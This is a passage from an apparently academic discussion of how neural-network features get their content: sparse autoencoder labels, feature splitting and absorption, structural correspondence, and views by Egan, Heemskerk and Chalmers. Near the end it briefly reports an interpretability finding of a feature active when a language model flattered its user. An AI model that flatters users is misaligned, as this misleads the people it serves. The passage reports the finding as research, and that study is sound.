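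A network with random weights still responds differently to different words. The word "dog" produces a similar pattern of activations each time it occurs, and an autoencoder can learn to pick out that pattern. The label "the word 'dog'" may then be perfectly accurate, and the feature might even meet Dretske's strict standard of indication on every text anyone tries. But training never gave the feature a function, and the random network performs no task for which it could be useful. Heap and colleagues' result therefore counts against treating a high label score as evidence of representation, but not against the weaker claim that the label describes what activates the feature.

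They did find that features of random networks mostly responded to one word or a few, while features in the later layers of trained networks responded to a wider variety of words. A feature that is active for "dog", "puppy" and "barked" can't depend only on the identity of one word. The usual scores don't reward this variety, because a label for a single word is easy to test and get right.

Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained network and made part of the autoencoder random instead. In one version, each feature's direction had to stay within about 37° of a random starting direction. Its labels had an average accuracy of 0.88, against 0.90 for the ordinary autoencoder. These close scores are less damaging than they seem, because training could still change the features considerably. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random direction is nearly at right angles to any particular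 target. Turning it 37° towards the target leaves 53° between them, a similarity of 0.6, where 1 is a perfect match. Training could also change when each feature was active. When the researchers fixed the weights that determine how features respond to the input at random values, only about 30% of the features scored above 0.7.

### One label for many features

A label can fit a feature well and also fit many others. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, examined 722 features from two language models that researchers had labelled by hand. The features had only 235 different labels, and 82.1% of the features shared a label with at least one other. "Plural nouns" alone covered 101 features. Identifying one of 722 features takes 9.5 bits of information (log₂ 722). A label provided 6.65 bits on average, which leaves about as much uncertainty as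 a choice between seven features.

McCann treats this as a failure of the labels, but sharing a label isn't always a mistake. Two printed copies of the word "dog" are different vehicles with the same content, and a network might have several features that represent plural nouns in different layers. A label can give the content correctly without identifying the vehicle. But the researchers' notes suggest many of these features differed in what they responded to. Some of the "plural nouns" features were active in algebra, some in scientific writing and some in several languages. In those cases the shared label omits part of the condition under which the feature is active.

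McCann proposes a test that would reveal such differences. The judge would read two texts, one that activates only the feature in question and one that activates only a similar feature, and say which fits the label better. If "plural nouns" described both features equally well, the judge would do no better than chance. *SAEExplainer* (2026) applies a related check to 2,000 features of Llama-3.1-8B, looking for features with very different directions but similar labels. Its own labelling method tended to produce more specific labels than those on Neuronpedia.

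### Splitting and absorption

More specific labels don't help if the features themselves depend on the size of the autoencoder. A small autoencoder might have one feature for dogs, while a larger one trained on the same network might have separate features for terriers, hounds and sheepdogs. This is called feature splitting. A researcher would then probably label a feature "terrier" instead of "dog", although the network's weights and activations are the same. With enough features, an autoencoder could have one for every input in its training set.

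The loss makes some of this predictable. Suppose a network has directions for three colours and three shapes, all at right angles, and a picture of a red circle activates "red" and "circle" at strength 1 each. An autoencoder with six features, one for each colour and shape, needs two of them to represent the picture, with a total strength of 2. An autoencoder with nine features could have one for each combination. Its "red circle" direction would point halfway between "red" and "circle" and need a strength of √2, or about 1.41. Both autoencoders rebuild the activations exactly, but the second has a smaller penalty on total strength. A researcher who labelled its nine features would find none for red and might wrongly conclude that the network can't combine colours and shapes freely.

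Absorption has a similar cause. Suppose texts about greyhounds activate both a "dog" direction and a "greyhound" direction at strength 1. The autoencoder can again reduce the penalty with a single greyhound feature that includes the dog direction. Its dog feature is then active for every dog except greyhounds. Chanin and colleagues, who named absorption, found a feature for words beginning with "s" that was inactive for the word "short" because a more specific feature was active in its place.

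By most of the measures in section 2, "dog other than a greyhound" is now a better label than "dog". But the network still treats greyhounds as dogs, since its activations for them have a strength of 1 along the dog direction. Any later layer that reads that direction will respond as usual. Lamsiyah and colleagues warn against treating an inactive feature as evidence that the information is absent. So when a feature fails to respond to an instance of its label, the problem may be in the label, the autoencoder or the network.

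Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of size directly in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*. They generated pairs of images that differed in exactly one attribute and checked whether the matching feature changed. For autoencoders trained on two image models, CLIP and DINOv2, more features could make the match worse, and moderate sizes worked best. *C²R* describes a modified training method that reduces both splitting and absorption but leaves the scores of the labels about the same. Those scores evidently don't measure either problem very well, probably because a narrow feature is as easy to describe as a broad one.

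For an indicator theory, splitting raises the question of which features have content. One answer is that "dog" and "terrier" can both be correct, at different levels of detail, if the network contains something that corresponds to each. But if the autoencoder has divided a direction that the network always uses as a whole, the finer features are part of the autoencoder's description and not of the network. Telling these cases apart requires evidence about which directions later layers use.

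### Labels based on effects

Some labels describe what a feature does to the output instead of what activates it. Researchers find these labels by increasing the feature's activity and checking which words become more probable. Lamsiyah and colleagues credit Gur-Arieh and colleagues (2025) with distinguishing the two kinds of label. McCann examined features with both kinds, including 101 labelled "plural nouns", 18 labelled "promotes plural verbs" and 25 labelled "promotes singular verbs".

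One feature could fit two labels, one based on the inputs that activate it and one based on its effects on the output. Suppose it is active for words like "dogs" and makes "are" more probable than "is" as the next word. Neander's theory fits the input label better, while Millikan's gives more weight to effects on the output. The labels are compatible here, since detecting a plural subject is useful for choosing the verb.

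Labels based on activating inputs and labels based on effects are most informative when they differ. Suppose the feature is also active for "news", which looks plural but takes a singular verb. We might label it "nouns ending in s" from the activating words alone and count this response as correct. But if the feature makes "are" more probable after "news", and this leads the model to write "the news are", it looks much more like a plural feature that is active in error. Labels based on effects can therefore help with misrepresentation, a problem that labels based only on activating inputs can't solve.

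Patching experiments can also produce misleading labels. Makelov and colleagues (2024) constructed a direction from two parts, one that tracked a concept but had no effect on the output, and one that could affect the output but was normally inactive. Patching the whole direction changed the model's answer through a route the model did not ordinarily use. A label based on that effect would describe something researchers can make the network do, rather than what the direction does during normal processing.

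### The strong feature hypothesis

We have assumed so far that there is a feature to label. Few researchers now doubt that networks represent many things as directions, and the Othello experiments in section 7 are good evidence for it. The strong feature hypothesis is the much broader claim that everything a network computes consists of operations on directions, each with a meaning that a person could state without describing the rest of the network. If this were true, a long enough list of labelled features would completely describe the network.

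One reason to doubt it is that some useful quantities have no simple connection with the input. A computer program that repeats an operation ten times needs a counter, and a network might have a feature with the same role. The texts that activated it when the count reached six might have nothing else in common, so every method in this section would probably classify it as meaningless. Someone who understood the procedure could easily explain the feature, but only by describing the procedure.

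Other contents may be represented by several directions together. Engels and colleagues found that some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle within a plane. Moving forward one day corresponds to a turn of about 51°, so the model can add three days by turning about 154°. An autoencoder might find seven directions in this plane, one for each day, and the seven labels could all be accurate but still leave out the circle, which explains how the model works out that three days after Thursday is Sunday.

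Another objection is that labels can postpone an explanation. Suppose we explain how a network recognises Arabic by pointing to an Arabic feature. We then need to know how the network computes that feature, and it matters whether it only checks for Arabic letters or also responds to grammar. Earlier features may provide part of the answer, but the explanation must eventually end in processing that doesn't use another feature for Arabic.

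Dennett made a similar point about minds. He argued that some of what a system knows is tacit, meaning that it consists only in how the system is disposed to behave and isn't written down anywhere inside it. A chess program may always move its knights legally even though no part of it represents the rule. It may also choose one move over another because the chosen move had a better average result in a search through thousands of continuations. Some internal state will record that result, but no state need represent why the move is better, such as that it protects the king.

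A defender could reply that the search still relies on features of each position that have ordinary labels, such as which pieces are under attack. That may well be true of many networks, and it is a good reason to keep looking for features, but it supports only the weaker claim that some of the computation uses features we can name. An indicator theory can assign content only to a state that accompanies some condition. If no state in the program accompanies greater safety for the king, the theory cannot assign that content to anything in the program, even though the program reliably chooses moves that protect the king.

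## Content from structure or from the interpreter's choice

In an indicator theory, each feature gets its content individually, from a condition that it accompanies. According to structural theories, a feature gets its content from its relations to other features, much as a dot on a map stands for a particular town partly because of where the other dots are. A more radical view is that nothing about the system fixes a feature's content, and that researchers choose whichever content helps them explain what the system does.

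### A pattern that matches the world

Suppose a network plans deliveries between three towns, Alder, Birch and Cedar. Birch is 30 km from Alder, Cedar is 40 km from Alder, and Birch and Cedar are 50 km apart. The network has two units, and its activations for the three towns are (0, 0), (3, 0) and (0, 4). The distances between these points are 3, 4 and 5, so each unit of distance between activations corresponds to 10 km. If the network finds the town nearest to Alder by comparing these distances, it will correctly choose Birch.

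The network can use the activations (3, 0) to plan a trip even when nothing in its input comes from Birch. It can also make mistakes. If training had put Cedar at (0, 2), the network would wrongly treat Cedar as the town nearest to Alder.

*Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (Williams, 2025) defines a structural correspondence as a way of pairing internal items with external ones so that relations among the internal items preserve the pattern of relations among the external ones. The two sets of relations can differ in kind. For example, differences between activations can match distances between towns. A well-known biological example is the place cells of the hippocampus, mentioned in section 6 as a candidate for a rat's cognitive map. Cells for neighbouring places strongly excite each other. In some models of how animals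 plan routes, the brain uses these connections to find the shortest path to a place where the animal isn't.

Place cells also indicate where the animal is, and a structural theory may need to rely partly on indication. If we moved every label on the circle of weekdays from section 8 forward by one day, so that the point for Thursday became "Friday", the relations between the points would stay the same. The structure alone therefore can't determine which point represents Thursday. That point differs from the others in its connection with the word "Thursday" in the model's input and output.

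### When a language model exploits the match

Researchers have found many structural correspondences in language models. Abdou and colleagues (2021) compared three models' responses to colour words with a standard measure of how similar the colours look to people, and found a modest but statistically significant match. Gurnee and Tegmark found directions that order events by date.

Williams argues that such matches don't establish content by themselves, because they are too easy to find. Distances between patterns of activity in a frog's brain might happen to match distances between asteroids in another galaxy. A match can also be a side effect of learning something else. The way people use the words "turquoise" and "navy" partly reflects how the colours look, so a model that had learned only how people use the words would still match the colours to some extent.

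For these reasons, Williams requires that the model exploit the correspondence. Its processing must be sensitive to the internal relations, and its success must depend on how well those relations match the external ones. Nicholas Shea uses the colour of neurons as an example of a match that fails the sensitivity requirement. Slight differences in their hue might correspond to something in a person's surroundings, but nothing in the brain responds to those differences.

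Merullo and colleagues found some evidence of sensitivity in language models. When a model correctly answered that the capital of Poland is Warsaw, certain layers added a particular pattern to the activations. When the researchers added the same pattern as the model was about to produce "China", it produced "Beijing" instead. The intervention had no effect in 37% of cases, and often only made the right city more likely.

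It is harder to test whether the model's success depends on a match with the world, because we first have to decide what counts as success. Suppose Poland moved its capital to Kraków and hardly anyone noticed. A model that still answered "Warsaw" would be wrong about Poland but right about what people write. Williams thinks the model's training determines which of these counts as success. Like Coelho Mollo and Millière in section 5, he argues that fine-tuning on people's ratings makes truth count as well as probability. The same objection applies, since raters who hadn't heard about Kraków would also prefer "Warsaw".

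Even a model trained only to predict text might exploit a match with the world. To imitate a writer who is bad at geography, for example, it could start from the real capital and then change the answer. Williams proposes testing this with cases where the facts differ from the statistics of text. People probably mention Australia more often with Sydney than with Canberra, its capital. Researchers could adjust a layer to match either the real capitals or the pairs of names in text more closely, and see which change improved performance more. If the first adjustment lowered a pretrained model's average loss from 2.00 to 1.90 and the second only to 1.97, the model would seem to be exploiting the match with real capitals.

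Chen and colleagues (2023) did part of this experiment. They trained probes to read the latitude and longitude of cities from the activations of two language models, then changed those activations. Shifting them away from the values for a city's true location made the models much worse at naming its country, while shifting them towards those values helped only slightly. But the researchers did not test the rival match with text, and they scored the models' answers for truth, although both models had learned only to predict text.

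If a structural theory is correct, a feature gets its content from its relations to other features. A one-word label for a feature may be correct, but a list of such labels leaves out those relations, just as a list of city names leaves out where the cities are on a map.

### Whether detectors have structure too

Ramsey counts maps, but not detectors, as representations, so he needs a clear difference between the two. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski (2017) argue in *Structural representations* that structural similarity is a "fuel of success", a relation that a system can exploit, and that this separates structural representations from mere detectors. Facchin replies that some detectors satisfy even the most demanding definition of a structural representation. Artiga's cricket and Morgan's plants in section 6 raised the same doubt.

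The float in a car's fuel tank, for example, sinks as the tank empties, so the order of its heights matches the order of the amounts of fuel. If a warning light comes on when the float reaches a certain height, the light is useful only because of this match. By a loose definition, the float is therefore a very simple map of the tank. Facchin concludes that structural representations fail Ramsey's job description challenge just as detectors do, though one could equally conclude that some detectors meet it. The question is still open, and Facchin remarks in *Maps, simulations, spaces and dynamics* that philosophers have made virtually every possible claim about structural representations, including that they are the same as indicators and that they are different.

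Mallory draws the distinction more usefully in *Formats of representation in large language models*. A set of states has analogue structure if the relations among them mirror relations in the world, as the heights of the float do. It is a structural representation only if some process computes with those relations. The warning light responds to the float's present height and never compares one height with another, so the float has only analogue structure.

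Language models compute with relations between patterns. An attention head, a component that moves information between words, takes a pattern from each of two words, multiplies the matching numbers and adds the results. For the patterns (2, 1) and (3, 1) this gives 7, and for (2, 1) and (−1, 2) it gives 0. The head therefore moves much more information between words with the first pair of patterns than between words with the second. The amount depends on how the two patterns are related, which neither pattern determines alone.

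The distinction is less sharp in practice. If a later unit has a weight of 1 from a dog unit and −1 from a fox unit, it responds to a simple relation between them, the difference in their activations. So even an image classifier may compute with some relations between its detectors, but far fewer than a network that uses a whole map.

Mallory allows that a network can have more than one kind of vehicle. In a language model, directions can carry content, and so can the distances between patterns that attention heads use. Some representations have no useful structure. The number that a model's vocabulary assigns to "dog", for example, may be arbitrary. Mallory also distinguishes what a network stores in its weights from what its activations represent while it processes an input. If Mallory is right, indication could explain the content of some vehicles and structure the content of others. A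 complete list of labelled directions would then omit whatever the distances represent.

### Egan's view that content is a gloss

Frances Egan accepts that the vehicles are real, since they are physical states with causes and effects, but she holds that no special relation between these states and the world gives them content. *A Deflationary Account of Mental Representation* separates a scientific theory of how a system works from the "gloss" that scientists add to make the theory easier to understand, and it places content in the gloss. The theory itself describes the mathematical function the system computes, how it computes it, and what its states usually correlate with in its normal environment.

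Marr's account of early vision, from section 3, is one of Egan's examples. The theory describes arithmetic on brightness values and adds that sharp changes in brightness usually occur at the edges of objects. Egan thinks these facts already explain why the arithmetic helps an animal see. In her view, saying that a state represents an edge connects the arithmetic to seeing, which is what we wanted to understand, but adds nothing to the explanation.

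In *How to Think about Mental Content*, Egan imagines a visual mechanism whose states correlate with edges on Earth. On another planet, where light behaves differently, an exact duplicate has states that correlate with shadows, and this helps animals there to see. A textbook for both planets could say that the mechanism represents "edgedows", a category that includes edges and shadows. On Egan's view, the only thing wrong with this description is that readers on both planets would find it much less helpful.

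Egan (2026) treats the frog's state from section 5 similarly in *Brains Blog precis of Deflating Mental Representation*. She says a researcher might choose "fly" to explain the frog's place in its environment, "food" to explain its survival, and "small dark moving thing" to explain how its prey-catching mechanism works. Millikan and Neander would then be answering different questions, and neither would be wrong about the frog.

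Heemskerk (2025), in *Decoding Cognitive Neuroscience*, gives the example of an area of the human brain that responds strongly to faces. Its activity also correlates with face-like shapes and with two dots above a curved line. On Egan's view, a researcher who says that the area represents faces chooses this content because readers are interested in how people recognise faces.

The same would apply to InceptionV1's dog unit. "Dog" might be the best label in a paper on how the network classifies breeds, and "dog-shaped image" in a paper on how generated pictures fool it. Whether a response to a fox was an error would then depend on the paper's purpose. We also wouldn't have to decide whether a direction that a larger autoencoder splits into several was really "dog" or "terrier". But Egan doesn't allow just any label. The state must correlate with the condition the label names, and the system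 must use the state in a way that helps with the task. "Share prices" would be a wrong label for the unit, because its activity has no connection with the stock market.

On this view, a feature's content is derived, like the content of the printed "72" on the thermometer in section 1. The view also applies to mental states in general, including researchers' purposes, so the regress from that section seems to return. Egan could answer that science can also explain researchers' behaviour without treating content as part of the theory. Someone who finds this unconvincing could still accept her view for networks only, and hold that people's thoughts have underived content but the features of InceptionV1 do not.

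Mace and Roskies, in *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*, object that scientists can't identify the vehicles without assigning content. Neuroscientists look for signals that correlate with something in an experiment, such as the appearance of a cue. They then revise both the content and what they take the vehicle to be, perhaps deciding that it is a group of cells rather than a single cell. Mace and Roskies think that if content is essential to finding the vehicle, it is inconsistent to treat the vehicle as real and the content as a gloss.

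How well this objection applies to a network depends on how researchers find the feature. A probe can find a dog direction only after someone has sorted the pictures into dogs and everything else. Researchers can pick out a single unit without sorting the pictures, and a sparse autoencoder finds its directions before anyone labels them. Egan also accepts that content can guide the search for a mechanism. In her reply to a similar comment on her 2026 article, she grants that researchers use content to describe what they want to explain, but denies that the explanation itself must refer to content.

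### Whether content can be part of the explanation

Heemskerk argues that content is sometimes part of the theory even by Egan's standards. Egan requires that scientists distinguish states partly by their content, so that a change in content would change the system, and that something other than the scientists' convenience determine the content.

His example is a study by Chang and Tsao (2017) of cells in macaque brains that respond to faces. The researchers described each face by 50 numbers, 25 for its shape and 25 for its appearance, such as skin texture. Each cell had its own list of 50 numbers, and its response to a face depended on the sum of those numbers, each multiplied by the face's corresponding number. We calculate a direction's strength in a network the same way.

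Suppose we reduce a face to two numbers, 2 for shape and 5 for appearance. A cell with the pattern (1, 0) gives 2, and a cell with the pattern (0, 1) gives 5. Both cells do the same kind of calculation, but one responds to shape and the other to appearance. Heemskerk concludes that Chang and Tsao distinguish the cells by their content. He argues that only the aspects of faces that the cells respond to explain why their patterns contain these numbers. This is his reply to a possible objection that the cells compute different mathematical functions because their patterns differ.

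Egan can answer this because the theory, as she describes it, already includes facts about what states respond to, though she doesn't call them content. The example shows that mathematics alone isn't enough to explain face recognition, but she doesn't claim that it is.

Heemskerk's stronger point is that the system itself restricts what its states can represent, regardless of what interests the scientist studying it. For a state to represent a condition, earlier stages must be able to detect that condition, and later stages must be able to decode it. Suppose a neuron fires 50 times a second for green and 100 times for blue, but later neurons treat any rate above 50 as 50. A scientist can use the neuron's activity to tell green from blue, but the rest of the brain can't, so the neuron doesn't represent the difference between them.

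He suggests three principles for finding research in which content is explanatory. The researchers should have a hypothesis about what the system itself can decode, describe the content in precise technical terms, and aim to explain an ability that involves the outside world. In Chang and Tsao's study, "shape" meets the second principle because they define it by measurements of points on 200 photographs, but "face" does not because they never define it.

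By these principles, "dog detector" is a gloss until someone defines "dog" precisely enough to test and shows that later layers can decode that condition. This is easier for InceptionV1 than for a brain, because researchers can read every weight. But a precise definition may make the content narrower. A mannequin's face can have exactly the shape that one of the macaque cells responds to, and the response would then be correct. With such content, which resembles Neander's, a dog detector's response to a fox may not be an error.

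### Information, use and whole propositions

Much of this disagreement is about whether content depends on what activates a state or on what the system does with it. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, David Chalmers compares principles of information, on which a state represents what it correlates with under the relevant conditions, with principles of use, on which it represents what it directs further processing and behaviour towards. He thinks information works well for perception but less well for abstract concepts such as addition or democracy. Use works better for those concepts but often leaves the content indeterminate.

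A calculator's circuit for "+" represents addition because of what the calculator does with two numbers, not because the circuit is active whenever addition is nearby. But if the calculator can't handle numbers above 99,999,999, the way it uses the circuit fits "addition of numbers up to that limit" just as well as "addition". Like many recent theorists, Chalmers therefore favours combining principles based on what a state indicates with principles based on how it is used.

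Some experiments on networks depend almost entirely on use. Meng and colleagues changed a middle layer of a language model so that the model said the Eiffel Tower was in Rome. The model also advised people to fly to Rome to see the tower. But in later tests of this method, an edited model didn't answer "the Eiffel Tower" when given the prompt "Rome has a tower called". The edited part seems to have represented something narrower than the fact that the tower is in Rome, perhaps only what to say once someone has mentioned the tower.

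The content in this example is a whole proposition, something that can be true or false. Chalmers argues that we can't understand a system just by listing the concepts active in it. If features for "kill" and "humans" are active, the system might represent "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Even if we know the proposition, we still need to know whether the system treats it as a goal, a fact or a supposition.

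Feng and colleagues (2024) took a step towards reading whole propositions from a language model's activations. They trained one probe to find names and another to find countries. Names and countries alone would not show who lived where, so a third probe determined which name went with which country. Together, the probes could produce propositions such as "Greg lives in Italy".

A single feature might also represent a proposition. Researchers at Anthropic labelled one feature as representing unsafe code, and its content could be "this code is unsafe". Another feature was active when the model flattered the user. Chalmers points out that a person can flatter someone without thinking about flattery, so this feature may correspond to a trait of the model rather than something the model represents.

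The label "dog" is similarly ambiguous. The word alone is neither true nor false, so if the dog unit can misrepresent a fox, "dog" must be short for something like "there is a dog in this picture". In a language model, a dog feature might be active for both "there is a dog here" and "there is no dog here". It would then be a mistake to read its activity as a claim that a dog is present, even if the feature does represent dogs.

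### Contents with no human equivalent

Researchers may have no word for some contents. Chang and Tsao's most important measure of face shape combines changes in the hairline, the width of the face and the height of the eyes. No ordinary word means this combination, and the average cell responded to about six such measures. Numbers can describe the content of one of these cells exactly, but the nearest label might be "wide face", which would omit much of what the cell responds to.

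Chalmers also allows for propositions that no human language can express, and suggests that researchers might need new notation to record them even imperfectly. In this case the researchers lack the concept, whereas the question in section 3 was whether a network can represent something when the network itself has no concept of it.

An indicator theory allows for such contents, since a state can accompany a condition that nobody has named. A structural theory might make them easier to describe. If a feature lies halfway between two colours we can name, and the model uses that position, we can say roughly what the feature represents without having a word for it. On Egan's view, a gloss that nobody could understand would serve no purpose, so researchers would have to choose a more familiar content or give only the mathematical description. There would be no further fact about the feature's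 real content to discover.

For anyone who thinks there is such a fact, a label's exceptions can be informative. Suppose a "dog" feature is consistently active for certain foxes and inactive for certain breeds of dog, and later layers rely on exactly this grouping to succeed at several tasks. The feature might then be a good detector of a category we have no name for, and the apparent errors would come from labeling it "dog".
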